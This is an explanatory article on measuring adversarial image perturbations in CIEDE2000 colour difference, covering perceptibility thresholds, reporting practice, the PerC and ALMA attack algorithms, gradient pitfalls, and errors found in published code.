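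Zhao and colleagues round their images to whole steps, and their perturbations are uneven in RGB. The average L2 norm that goes with the 57.10 implies an RMS change of about half a step per channel value, but the largest change in each image averages 17 steps.

### What the other rules let through

The mean is a worse guide than C2 to concentrated changes. In the table it falls as the change gathers into fewer pixels, and it makes the spot look about 30 times smaller than the even change. The difference between the rules is clearest when each one serves as a limit on a 299 × 299 image:

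| Limit | A perturbation that still passes |
|---|---|
| Mean of at most 0.19 | 170 pixels turn from black to white |
| C2 of at most 57.10 | 89 pixels change by 6.0, or one pixel by 57 |
| 99th percentile of at most 1 | 894 pixels change by any amount |
| Maximum of at most 1 | Every pixel changes by 1, for a C2 of 299 |

If $\tau$ is the same everywhere, a cap on each pixel, $\Delta E_i \le \tau$, is equivalent to a limit on the maximum. The cap can also vary across the image, for example to allow larger differences in textured areas. A per-pixel cap is the easiest rule to connect with published thresholds, since these concern one pair of colours at a time.

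Unlike an L∞ limit, a cap in ΔE00 also allows larger changes to a channel in some colours than in others. With a cap of 1, the blue channel can change by only one step in a middle grey but by more than 15 steps in the saturated green patch.

A cap doesn't limit how many pixels change. Zhao and colleagues make this criticism of I-FGSM, a standard attack that works under an L∞ limit. In their targeted tests, its largest RGB change averaged only 1.6 steps, but it changed so many pixels that C2 averaged 318, an RMS of more than 1. A limit on C2 therefore complements a cap by ruling out a moderate change to the whole picture, while the cap rules out the spot.

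A limit on a percentile does not restrict the differences above it, so percentiles are better for describing a perturbation than for limiting it. Several percentiles together show how the differences are distributed. *Quantitative Analysis of Pictorial Color Image Difference*, a study of printed pictures, uses the whole cumulative curve, which gives the share of measurements below each ΔE. It finds that the curve and statistics derived from it can specify when two pictures match visually.

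### Why 1 became the threshold

Many guides give a ΔE of 1 as the just-noticeable difference. John Seymour, a colour scientist who specialises in printing, concludes on the blog John the Math Guy (2017) that the ΔE unit and the just-noticeable difference have separate histories.

Seymour traces the just-noticeable difference in colour to the physicist David MacAdam. In experiments published in 1942, an observer repeatedly adjusted one colour until it matched another. The matches varied slightly, and MacAdam took their spread as a measure of the smallest differences a person can see.

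The unit of ΔE comes from the Munsell system, a collection of colour samples arranged in visually equal steps. One unit is the size of one step on a scale of 100 levels of grey. The CIE report that defines CIEDE2000 does not cite MacAdam or contain the phrase "just noticeable difference".

According to *Six Things You Should Not Do With CIELAB* (Seymour, 2022), CIELAB was developed mainly to decide whether a product's colour was within tolerance, and its developers intended 1 ΔE to be a tight tolerance for every colour. Luo likewise describes the development of more than 40 formulas from XYZ as a search for an objective way to make colour decisions in industry. The value of 1 therefore seems to have started as a limit on the colour difference a customer should accept and only later become a threshold for what people can see.

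As John the Math Guy points out, CIEDE2000's developers tuned it on experiments with small colour differences, so that one unit would be about equally noticeable throughout colour space. This doesn't make one unit the smallest visible difference. In the RIT–DuPont experiments, observers judged colour differences against a pair of near-greys one CIELAB unit apart, which they had to be able to tell apart for the comparison to work.

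People commonly use a revised threshold of 2.3 for plain CIELAB distance (ΔE76), usually citing Sharma's *Digital Color Imaging Handbook* (2003). The Colour software library has a named constant for the just-noticeable difference in ΔE76 but not in ΔE00.

The figure of 2.3 can't be converted into a ΔE00 threshold, because the ratio between the two measures depends on the colour. When blue rises by 15, ΔE76 is 4.6 times as large as ΔE00 on the green patch but only 1.1 times as large on the middle grey. *Delta E*, an online guide to colour measurement, repeats the colour scientist Billmeyer's advice never to convert between formulas with an average factor. Billmeyer also advised treating a calculated difference as a first approximation until people have confirmed it by eye.

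### The four bands

Rony and colleagues divide colour differences into four bands: imperceptible below 1, visible on close examination from 1 to 2, perceptible at a glance from 2 to 10, and different colours above 10. They cite no source for this scale. The documentation of *color-delta-e*, a small JavaScript package on npm, gives nearly the same bands and credits them to a software developer's online tutorial. It applies them to "Delta E" in general rather than to one formula. Neither the paper nor the documentation mentions an experiment, so the bands are best treated as an unverified rule of thumb that may be roughly right.

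Other scales use different boundaries. Techkon, which makes measuring instruments for printers, calls a difference "unnoticeable" only up to 0.2 and "noticeable" by 1.0, so a ΔE of 0.8 is noticeable on Techkon's scale but invisible on the other.

### Seeing a difference and accepting it

Datacolor (2022), another instrument maker, distinguishes the perceptibility limit, which is the just-noticeable difference between a standard and a batch, from the acceptability limit, which is the largest difference a buyer will accept. Such scales tend to blur the two. Industrial tolerances are usually based on acceptability.

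These tolerances vary widely by trade. In printing, John the Math Guy describes a ΔE00 of 2 as very good and 6 as merely "pleasing". The car industry often requires a difference of less than 0.5, measured with the older CMC formula. People may still see a difference that a printer would accept, so a paper can't use a print tolerance of 2 to show that a perturbation is imperceptible.

Acceptability can nevertheless say something about visibility, because people can't object to a difference that they don't see. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptable Color Differences for Printed Color Samples*, tested this kind of judgement with squares of printed colour, 5 cm wide, that touched along one edge. In each of three sessions, observers rated 450 pairs as showing no difference, an acceptable difference or an unacceptable one. The researchers then looked for the ΔE00 that best separated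 the pairs most observers accepted from those most rejected:

| Session | Best cut-off in ΔE00 | Pairs on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Students, daylight | 1.12 | 72% |
| Professional inspectors, daylight | 0.76 | 83% |
| Students, LED viewing booth | 0.72 | 76% |
| All combined | 0.76 | 75% |

The combined cut-off of 0.76 is lower than the supposed threshold of visibility, 1. Since 0.76 separates the pairs at least as well as 1 would, most observers must have rejected at least half of the pairs with differences between 0.76 and 1. All of those differences count as imperceptible on Rony and colleagues' scale.

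The experiment shows that a colour difference below 1 can't serve as a guarantee, at least for large, uniform patches side by side. It doesn't provide a new universal threshold, because the cut-off changed with the observers and the lighting, and it misclassified a quarter of the pairs. Observers also contradicted their earlier verdicts when they saw the same pair again, the students in daylight 23 per cent of the time and the inspectors 16.5 per cent.

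### From patches to photographs

A photograph is a different stimulus, and researchers have studied it separately for decades. In *Colorimetric tolerances of digital images*, Stokes (1991) altered the lightness, chroma and hue of whole scenes with ten functions. Stokes derived tolerances by probit analysis, which fits a curve to the share of responses at each size of change and takes a threshold from that curve. Scene content did not significantly affect the tolerances, but CIELAB, CMC and one other formula of the time could not model them accurately.

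*Colorimetric Thresholds for Printed Images* (2001) later used seven transformations of standard pictures, including contrast compression. The work was connected with a CIE committee, whose technical report covers pairs of images viewed side by side in the same medium and lighting. The study of printed pictures that used cumulative curves also found that a visual match between two pictures needs a tighter colour tolerance than the usual checks on a printing press.

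None of this gives a threshold for adversarial perturbations. The transformations in these experiments change large areas together, for example by reducing the contrast of a whole picture, while an adversarial perturbation can vary from one pixel to the next. Its visibility also depends on the pattern of the changes, which a list of per-pixel differences doesn't record. A ΔE00 of 1 at every pixel might be easy to see as a colour cast over a sky but hard to see as fine noise in grass.

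### Reporting a colour difference for an image

C2 values for images of different sizes are not comparable until each is divided by the root of its pixel count. An RMS difference of 0.19 corresponds to these totals:

| Image size | C2 |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 6.1 |
| 299 × 299 | 57.1 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 196 |

Read the other way, a C2 of 57.10 on a 32 × 32 image would mean an RMS difference of 1.8 per pixel.

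Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ makes changes that cover the whole image comparable across image sizes, but it can hide a local change. If the same 89-pixel spot is in a 1000 × 1000 photograph instead, C2 is still 57.1, but the RMS falls from 0.19 to 0.06. This is a reason to report the image size and the upper end of the distribution along with the RMS.

Papers are hard to compare for reasons other than image size. For the untargeted form of one attack, Zhao and colleagues report a mean C2 of 26.62, while Rony and colleagues report a median of 1.07 against an undefended ResNet-50, another image classifier. Reducing the images from 299 pixels a side to 224, the usual input size for ResNet-50, would lower the total by only a quarter. The rest of the difference may come from the different models, the use of a mean in one paper and a median in the other, and the errors that Rony and colleagues found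 in the original CIEDE2000 code.

Their own attack has a median total of 0.13 on the same model, which is less than the colour difference from changing a single middle-grey pixel by one step. Either most of those changes are too small for an ordinary image file to store, or the totals are on a different scale.

A useful report on a perturbation would follow these steps:

1. Save the perturbed image in its final format, reload it, and compute ΔE00 at every pixel against the original at the same size.
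2. State the image dimensions, the white point and the three $k$ factors.
3. Give the RMS difference for each image. C2 can accompany it, but shouldn't replace it.
4. Give the median, the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles and the maximum, along with the share of pixels above 1 and above 2.
5. Show a map of the differences, because 89 scattered pixels and 89 adjacent ones have identical statistics.
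6. Across a set of images, report the worst cases as well as the average, since a low average can include a few images with obvious damage.
7. Describe the result as a size in ΔE00, and keep the word "imperceptible" for images that people have actually looked at.

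## Finding the smallest colour change that fools a classifier

In the smallest-distance problem, the attacker looks for the misclassified image with the lowest accumulated colour difference (C2) from the original. No formula gives that image directly, so the three published algorithms all start from the original and adjust it in small steps, guided by gradients. A gradient lists how fast some quantity changes as each pixel value changes. The attacker uses one gradient to make an error more likely and another to reduce the colour difference. These two goals usually conflict, because the image with the least colour difference is the original, which the classifier gets right. The algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

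### PerC-C&W: a penalty with a weight

Zhao and colleagues based their first attack, PerC-C&W, on the one by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \lambda f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The function $f$ is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. It stops falling at $-\kappa$, so after the attack has reached its confidence margin, only the distance is left to improve. PerC-C&W keeps $f$ and replaces the squared L2 norm with the accumulated colour difference:

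$$C_2(x, x') + \lambda f(x').$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack prioritises fooling the classifier over keeping the colour difference small. If it is too small, the classifier still labels the final image correctly. If it is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. The best value depends on the image and the model, and Rony and colleagues note that it can vary by orders of magnitude.

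PerC-C&W therefore runs a binary search over $\lambda$ for each image. It completes a full optimisation with one value, then tries a smaller value if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed, and keeps the best image. With the largest budget, it does nine runs of 1,000 iterations each. Each iteration uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.01.

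The starting value matters a lot when there are only a few runs. Zhao and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and kept the one with the smallest average perturbation. They acknowledge that this multiplies the work by five, which brings the largest budget to 45,000 iterations per image. They chose 10 or 100 for PerC-C&W and 0.1 or 1 for the original attack. Larger values are expected for PerC-C&W because C2 is typically in the tens or hundreds when the squared L2 norm is around 1.

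The new penalty also isn't squared, unlike the old one. When the attack moves a distance $s$ from the original image, a squared penalty grows with $s^2$, so the gain in $f$ always outweighs it if the step is small enough. C2 grows in proportion to $s$. If $\lambda$ is below a certain threshold, even the first step adds more penalty than the gain in $f$ can offset, so leaving the original image doesn't help the attack. A bad starting value of $\lambda$ therefore does more harm than in the original attack.

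The main advantage of PerC-C&W is its simplicity. Any distance with a usable gradient can replace C2. Rony and colleagues used the same method, with their own CIEDE2000 code, as a baseline for their attack.

### PerC-AL: alternating steps

Zhao and colleagues' second attack, PerC-AL, has no $\lambda$. They took the idea from DDN, an L2 attack that Rony and others had published in 2019. DDN tightens its limit on the L2 norm whenever the current image fools the classifier and loosens it whenever it doesn't. PerC-AL uses the same test to choose between two kinds of step:

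1. Check whether the current image fools the classifier.
2. If it doesn't, compute the gradient of the classification loss, scale it to length $\alpha_l$, and change $\delta$ in the direction that makes an error more likely.
3. If it does, compute the gradient of C2, scale it to length $\alpha_c$, and change $\delta$ in the direction that reduces the colour difference.
4. Add $\delta$ to the original, clip the result to the valid range and round it to 8 bits per channel.
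5. After a fixed number of iterations, return the image with the smallest C2 among those that fooled the classifier.

The image crosses the boundary between right and wrong labels again and again, and the crossings become finer as the steps shrink. Both lengths follow a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For targeted attacks the values are:

| Point in the run | Classification step $\alpha_l$ | Colour step $\alpha_c$ |
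|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| End | 0.01 | 0.05 |

For the easier untargeted attacks, $\alpha_c$ starts at 0.1. Step lengths are L2 norms on the 0–1 scale. A 299 × 299 image has 268,203 channel values, so a step of length 1, spread evenly, would change each value by about half of one 8-bit level, and a step of length 0.01 would change each by about 0.005 of a level.

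PerC-AL rounds only the image it tests and keeps the running total in $\delta$ unrounded. Rounding $\delta$ itself would erase such small steps. When $\delta$ is left unrounded, small steps in the same direction add up until they move a value to the next level.

The classification step changes pixels wherever the classifier is sensitive, regardless of their colour. This includes pixels on a grey wall, and the colour step then undoes the most visible changes. At each pixel, the gradient of C2 is proportional to the current ΔE00 multiplied by the rate at which ΔE00 grows. Raising blue by one level gives a ΔE00 of about 0.6 on a middle grey but at most about 0.03 on the saturated green patch. Both factors are therefore about twenty times larger on the grey, so the colour step reverses the change there hundreds of times faster. After many alternations, the remaining changes are mostly those that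 influence the classifier and add little to C2.

An attacker who wants a confidence margin can change the test in the first step to require that a wrong class's score lead by $\kappa$. PerC-AL then takes classification steps until the image reaches that margin.

PerC-AL does not need to search for a weight, and its images still fool the classifier after being saved in 8-bit format. But the user has to choose the starting and final lengths of both steps, and these can be poorly matched. At the end of the schedule above, a colour step is five times as long as a classification step, so if the two directions were exactly opposed, undoing one colour step would take five classification steps.

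### Moving the change into busy areas

Small changes are harder to see in foliage or fur than in a clear sky, but C2 counts them equally. Zhao and colleagues tested an optional weight that makes changes in textured areas cheaper. For each pixel and channel, they compute the standard deviation of the values in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. They cap the highest 5 per cent of these values and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. With this texture map $\sigma$, the colour step of PerC-AL minimises

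$$\big\| (1 - \sigma) \cdot \Delta E_{00}(x, x') \big\|_2$$

instead of plain C2. In a perfectly flat area $\sigma$ is 0 and the full difference counts. Where $\sigma$ is 0.8, a ΔE00 of 5 counts as 1.

At the capped values $\sigma$ is exactly 1, so the weight is zero. A change of any size there adds no colour penalty, and the colour step never reverses it. The only limit on such changes is that PerC-AL stops adding to the perturbation once the classifier misclassifies the image. Multiplying by $1 - 0.9\sigma$, for example, would keep a small penalty everywhere. Implementers also have to choose how to combine the map's three channels, because ΔE00 has only one value per pixel and the paper doesn't specify a rule.

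The evidence for the texture weight is one photograph, attacked with and without the weight at a margin of 40. As intended, the weighted attack changes smooth regions less and busy ones more. Zhao and colleagues give no success rates or average perturbation sizes for this variant and leave a closer study to future work. The idea is plausible, but we can't tell from one photograph how often it helps.

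### ALMA: a weight that adjusts itself

Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA, keeps a weight like $\lambda$ but adjusts it as the attack runs. It uses an augmented Lagrangian method. Such methods are long established in optimisation, but Rony and colleagues knew of no earlier use in adversarial attacks.

ALMA first restates what counts as an error. With the scores in descending order $Z_{(1)}, Z_{(2)}, Z_{(3)}, \dots$, it computes

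$$d = \frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

This is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it is never greater than 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves $d$ unchanged, so a model can't distort the attack merely by producing very large scores. ALMA then minimises the distance plus a penalty that depends on $d$:

$$D(x', x) + P(d, \rho, \mu), \qquad P = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1 - \rho d} & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

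The multiplier $\mu$ takes the place of $\lambda$ and is the slope of the penalty at $d = 0$, the boundary between correct and incorrect classification. The penalty parameter $\rho$ controls how sharply the slope changes on either side. When $\rho$ is large, the penalty is steep while the classifier is correct and nearly flat once it is wrong.

At every iteration, ALMA computes the slope of the penalty at the current $d$ and moves the multiplier towards it:

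$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\mu + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial d}.$$

With $\mu$ and $\rho$ both at their starting value of 1, the rule gives:

| Current image | $d$ | Slope of $P$ | New $\mu$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | New $\mu$, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.5 | 2.13 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misclassified | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

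At each step, ALMA raises the weight on misclassification if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier is wrong, until the goals of fooling the classifier and keeping the colour change small roughly balance. PerC-C&W, by contrast, has to complete a run before it is clear whether its weight was too high or too low.

The smoothing factor $\alpha$ keeps $\mu$ from jumping to high values, which would make the penalty drive the image much further from the original than necessary. On one handwritten digit, an L2 version of ALMA ended with a norm of 2.13 without smoothing and 1.71 with $\alpha = 0.9$. Rony and colleagues use 0.9 for 1,000 iterations and 0.5 for 100, because a short run has too few iterations for slow adjustments.

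The penalty parameter $\rho$ changes less often. Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies it by 1.2 if it hasn't yet found any misclassified image and $d$ has not fallen by at least 5 per cent. A larger $\rho$ makes a misclassified image easier to find but tends to increase the final distance.

A standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly solves the problem for one value of the multiplier $\mu$ before updating $\mu$. Rony and colleagues found this too slow to compete with attacks that finish in a few hundred iterations, so they update the image and the multiplier together.

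ALMA also chooses an initial step size for each image by searching for the step along the gradient of $d$ that brings the distance to a preset value, 0.05 for CIEDE2000. The step size stays constant until the attack finds its first misclassified image, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. The user has to set the preset distance, and Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the distance the attack is expected to reach. This takes some prior knowledge, which a few trial runs can supply.

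ALMA has the advantage that nearly all its settings work unchanged across distance measures. Rony and colleagues ran it with L1, L2, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS and changed only the initial distance setting. However, its published version lacks PerC-AL's rounding and confidence margin. It clips pixel values to the valid range but doesn't round them, so saving the result may undo the attack. It also requires only that $d$ be negative. One could add a margin, but a fixed value of $d$ would not correspond to a fixed difference in scores.

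### What each attack costs

Rony and colleagues measure cost in passes through the classifier. A forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes their gradient. They prefer this to running time because it doesn't depend on the hardware or on how well someone has optimised the code. The averages per image on three ResNet-50 models are:

| Attack with CIEDE2000 | Forward passes | Backward passes |
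|---|---|---|
| C&W baseline, 9 × 1,000 | 5,635 | 5,632 |
| PerC-AL, 100 iterations | 201 | 100 |
| PerC-AL, 1,000 iterations | 2,001 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The baseline uses fewer than 9,000 forward passes and fewer than 9,000 backward passes, presumably because it stops runs that are no longer improving. PerC-AL needs two forward passes per iteration, probably one for the gradient and one to test the rounded image. Its colour steps don't need a gradient from the classifier, so an implementation that attacks one image at a time could skip many of the backward passes, but the code evidently computes them anyway.

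Even 11,000 passes per image may be practical for a single evaluation. The gap matters more for adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the training images repeatedly while the model learns. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for developing PerC-AL.

Counting passes leaves out the time needed to compute the colour difference. Rony and colleagues argue that computation outside the classifier usually takes negligible time by comparison. That is reasonable for a large network, but CIEDE2000 needs several roots, powers and trigonometric functions per pixel, so it could take a noticeable share of the time with a very small classifier.

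### Where the gradient fails

All three attacks rely on software that derives gradients automatically from the code for ΔE00. At several points, the CIEDE2000 formula gives a valid colour difference, but its gradient is useless or undefined.

The most common problem is the square root $\sqrt{u}$, whose slope, $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. *Analysis of NaN Divergence in Training Monocular Depth Estimation Model* (2023) traces failed training runs of a depth-estimating network to a loss with such a root. In a simulation, the large gradients kept the loss from falling below 0.001. A loss of exactly zero produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every later calculation.

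C2 takes a square root in each pixel's ΔE00 and another over the whole sum. The gradient of a square root is undefined at zero, and every attack starts with zero colour difference. PerC-AL avoids this problem at the outer root because its first step is a classification step, which changes the image before a colour gradient is needed. But rounding leaves many pixels unchanged, and the inner root's gradient is still undefined at each of them.

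The code has to leave out the square root in ΔE00 and sum the expressions under it over all pixels, which gives $C_2^2$ directly. Squaring ΔE00 after computing it doesn't help, because the software then multiplies zero by infinity when computing the gradient. This change doesn't otherwise affect PerC-AL, since the gradients of $C_2$ and $C_2^2$ point the same way and the attack rescales them to a fixed length. In PerC-C&W, it would change the balance set by $\lambda$.

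Another remedy is to add a constant under each root. It has to be very small because it gives every unchanged pixel a spurious colour difference. With a constant of 0.0001, each unchanged pixel has a ΔE00 of 0.01, and an unaltered 299 × 299 image has a C2 of 3. With a constant of $10^{-8}$, the image's C2 is 0.03.

Pure black causes a similar failure. The conversion to CIELAB uses a cube root for most colours and a straight line near black, and *Material optimization of optical properties of particulate products by transition matrix method* (2026) confirms that the two parts meet smoothly. But to keep the gradient intact, programmers often compute both branches for every value and pick one with a mask, as *An End-to-End Differentiable Forward Model for High-Energy Diffraction Microscopy* (2026) describes for its own code. At black, the unused cube root has an infinite slope, which the mask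 multiplies by zero, again giving NaN. Substituting a harmless value into the unused branch prevents this.

Grey pixels are a problem because hue is undefined at grey and chroma has no gradient there. Chroma rises in every direction from grey, like the surface of a cone from its tip. *Material optimization* recommends squared chroma as a smooth substitute when the goal is a neutral colour, but CIEDE2000 uses the difference between two chromas, so an attack can't simply square them.

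Hue, which a perfect grey doesn't have, is extremely unstable close to grey. At a chroma of 0.01, a sideways shift of 0.01 turns the hue by 45°. Converting an sRGB grey typically leaves tiny nonzero values of $a^*$ and $b^*$, and code that checks only for exact zeros then computes the hue from rounding error. It is safer to treat every colour below some small chroma as grey and to compute the size of the hue difference without any angle:

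$$(\Delta H')^2 = (\Delta a')^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2 - (\Delta C')^2.$$

Hue still enters through $T$, but the formula multiplies $T$ by chroma, so this influence fades near grey.

The formula's small jumps at opposite hues are less of a worry, because the software still returns a gradient there, taken from whichever side of the jump the colour is on. An occasional step then raises ΔE00 slightly where the gradient predicted a fall. Sharma, Wu and colleagues note in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations* that the older CMC and CIE94 formulas have continuous first derivatives, so their gradients would be more reliable in an attack, but they would measure perceived difference less accurately.

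Rounding causes the opposite problem, a gradient of zero, because a small change in a pixel value usually leaves its rounded value the same. The gradient then gives the attack no information about how to change the image. *An End-to-End Differentiable Forward Model* solved this problem for rounded pixel coordinates with a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the result but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. *WISE* (2022), a paper on imitating artistic styles, says that this works well for reducing an image to a fixed number of colour levels, which is what saving to 8 bits does. PerC-AL does the same thing by computing gradients at the rounded image and applying them to the unrounded $\delta$.

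Clipping a colour value also removes its gradient, as *Neural Field Classifiers via Target Encoding and Classification Loss* (2024) reports. If an attack pushes a channel from 255 to 260 and then differentiates through the clipping, neither the classifier nor the colour difference provides a gradient to bring the value back. PerC-AL avoids this by taking its gradients at the clipped image. In the published algorithm, though, $\delta$ can still push values outside the valid range, and later steps have to bring them back before the pixel changes. ALMA keeps values in range by clipping the image after every step.

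Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every $w$, and optimising $w$. PerC-C&W inherits this. The price is slow movement near the edges. A change of 0.01 in $w$, roughly one Adam step at the learning rate used, moves channel values by these amounts:

| Channel value | Movement in 8-bit levels |
|---|---|
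| 128 | 1.3 |
| 15 or 240 | 0.28 |
| 1 or 254 | 0.02 |

Saturated colours usually have at least one channel close to 0 or 255. PerC-C&W is therefore slow to change some of the colours where CIEDE2000 allows the largest changes. This may partly explain why it needs so many iterations.

A measure that predicts visibility well can still be hard to minimise. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) presents a model for predicting visible differences in images and video, and reports that using it as a loss for reconstructing images worked less well when the starting image was noisy or far from the reference. It converged well when the starting image was close. Attacks start at the reference, so they may avoid the worst of this problem, at least while the perturbation is small.

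Programmers can check a gradient by changing one channel value slightly, recomputing ΔE00 at high precision and comparing its rate of change with the gradient the software computes. The check should include greys, black, saturated blues and values at the edge of the range. Sharma and colleagues' test pairs can't replace this check because they provide only ΔE00 values, and a function can return the right value with the wrong gradient.

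### The errors in the PerC code

Zhao and colleagues released their code along with a version of CIEDE2000 that supports automatic differentiation. When Rony and colleagues compared PerC-AL with ALMA, PerC-AL produced much larger colour differences. They found errors in the released code's CIEDE2000 function that made both its values and its gradients wrong. To verify this, they ran that function and their own on Sharma and colleagues' test pairs.

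They don't say which part of the formula was wrong or how large the errors were. The pairs are in CIELAB coordinates, so the errors they exposed must be in the difference formula, not in the conversion from sRGB. Within the formula, a mistake in the rotation term would mainly affect blues, while one in the chroma weight would affect nearly every coloured pixel.

Zhao and colleagues last revised their paper in March 2020, before Rony and colleagues reported the errors, and no published correction seems to have followed. The revision fixed a separate problem with how the code normalised images. This fix changed the transfer results but not the claims based on them.

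The errors affect the paper's conclusions to different degrees:

| Conclusion | How far the errors reach |
|---|---|
| PerC attacks produce smaller colour differences than RGB attacks | Directly exposed, because the C2 values presumably come from the same faulty function |
| PerC-AL reaches a lower C2 than PerC-C&W in fewer iterations | Still informative about the two searches, but for a function that isn't quite CIEDE2000 |
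| PerC images have larger RGB norms, and the attacks succeed and transfer at the stated rates | The measurements stand, since none of them uses ΔE00, but a correct formula would have led to different images |
| PerC images look better in side-by-side examples | Readers can still judge the pictures, but not how much CIEDE2000 contributed to them |

Rony and colleagues' comparison of PerC-AL with ALMA is affected too, because PerC-AL used wrong gradients while ALMA used correct ones. The difference between their results therefore doesn't measure how much better ALMA's algorithm is. A fair test would run both with the same verified colour function. Rony and colleagues' C&W baseline is better evidence of the algorithm's advantage, because it applies the PerC-C&W method with their own colour function.

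The faulty function may have spread to other projects. The paper by Zhao and colleagues has 153 citations in Scopus. In *Differentiable Colour Difference Functions*, a post on the discussion page of the Colour software library, JoniSuominen names the PerC repository as one of the few packages that offer such functions for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and doesn't mention any errors. Anyone who takes code from the repository should first run the 34 test pairs on it.

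Rony maintains *adv-lib*, a PyTorch library of attacks that includes PerC-AL, ALMA and a CIEDE2000 distance based on Sharma and colleagues' paper, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The index dates the library's last recorded update to August 2025. A researcher could use the library to recompute C2 for Zhao and colleagues' attacks and find out how many of their colour-difference results still hold.

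## What the CIEDE2000 attack experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested PerC-C&W and PerC-AL on 1,000 photographs, each 299 × 299 pixels, from a set made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The classifier was an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, they ran three attacks that measure perturbations with RGB norms: I-FGSM with L∞, and the Carlini–Wagner attack and DDN with L2.

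Every attack fooled the classifier on every image, so what separates them is the size of the perturbations. With the largest budgets, the targeted attacks had these averages:

| Attack | L2 (0–1 scale) | L∞ (8-bit steps) | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

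All the C2 values are provisional because of the errors in the CIEDE2000 code.

I-FGSM has the smallest L∞, DDN the smallest L2 and PerC-AL the smallest C2, so the best attack on each measure is one designed around it. Zhao and colleagues present the low C2 values as confirmation that their attacks work as designed. The increase in RGB distance is more informative. PerC-AL halves C2 compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its L2 norm is 23 per cent larger and its largest change is twice as large.

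These perturbations are large only in relative terms, because PerC-AL's RMS change is still about half an 8-bit step per channel value. The largest changes are confined to a few places and grow as the search continues. Between 100 and 1,000 iterations, PerC-AL's C2 falls from 69.49 to 57.10 and its L2 norm from 1.30 to 1.13, while its L∞ norm rises from 11.98 to 17.04. This is the pattern to expect if the attack gradually finds the pixels and channels where changes add least to the CIEDE2000 difference.

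PerC-C&W needs many iterations to reduce C2 substantially. With three runs of 100 iterations, its C2 is 150.44, 6 per cent below the original attack's 159.85, and its L2 norm is more than twice as large. With nine runs of 1,000 iterations, the reduction in C2 reaches 41 per cent. PerC-AL achieves almost as low a C2 in 100 iterations as PerC-C&W does in nine runs of 1,000.

### Half of a small difference

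For untargeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues report C2 for images that only just cross into a wrong class and for confidence margins of 20 and 40. Converted to an RMS colour difference per pixel, the averages are:

| Attack | Just misclassified | κ = 20 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.86 | 1.26 | 1.93 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| PerC-C&W | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
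| PerC-AL | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

(Readers who look up the first column in Zhao, Liu and Larson's *Supplementary Material* will find a caption that calls these results targeted. The paper's main text makes clear that they are untargeted.)

At κ = 40, C2 averages 115.17 for PerC-AL and 241.92 for Carlini–Wagner. Even at this margin, the average difference per pixel is below 1 for every attack except I-FGSM. If a difference of 0.18 is already invisible, reducing it to 0.09 makes no visible change, so a lower C2 does not necessarily mean a less visible perturbation.

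This fits Zhao and colleagues' expectation that the benefit would be minor for small perturbations and greater at high confidence. The absolute gap from Carlini–Wagner grows from 0.09 per pixel to 0.42, which makes it more likely that one perturbation is visible where the other isn't. The proportional reduction is about the same in all three columns, between 51 and 53 per cent.

An average below 1 doesn't show that the changes are invisible either, since a few of them could still be large. The paper and its supplement print example images at κ = 40, and Zhao and colleagues judge that the PerC versions look better, especially in smooth areas of saturated colour. If they are right, some of the differences must be visible despite the low averages. An average over 1,000 photographs also doesn't show how many of them contain smooth, unsaturated areas, such as a pale sky or a grey wall, where Zhao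 and colleagues concede that neither kind of perturbation hides well.

### Compression and fewer colour levels

A larger RGB perturbation helps an attacker only if it also works better. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues applied two proposed defences to the images made with margins of 20 and 40. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds each channel to fewer levels. With 4 bits instead of 8, for example, the levels are 17 steps apart, so a change of one or two steps usually disappears but occasionally pushes a value to the next level.

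Raising the margin from 20 to 40 made all the attacks more robust overall. PerC-C&W survived better than the original Carlini–Wagner attack in every test, and PerC-AL did consistently better than DDN. I-FGSM was the most robust, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its changing every pixel, though this also made its images look worse. They plot these results as curves without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

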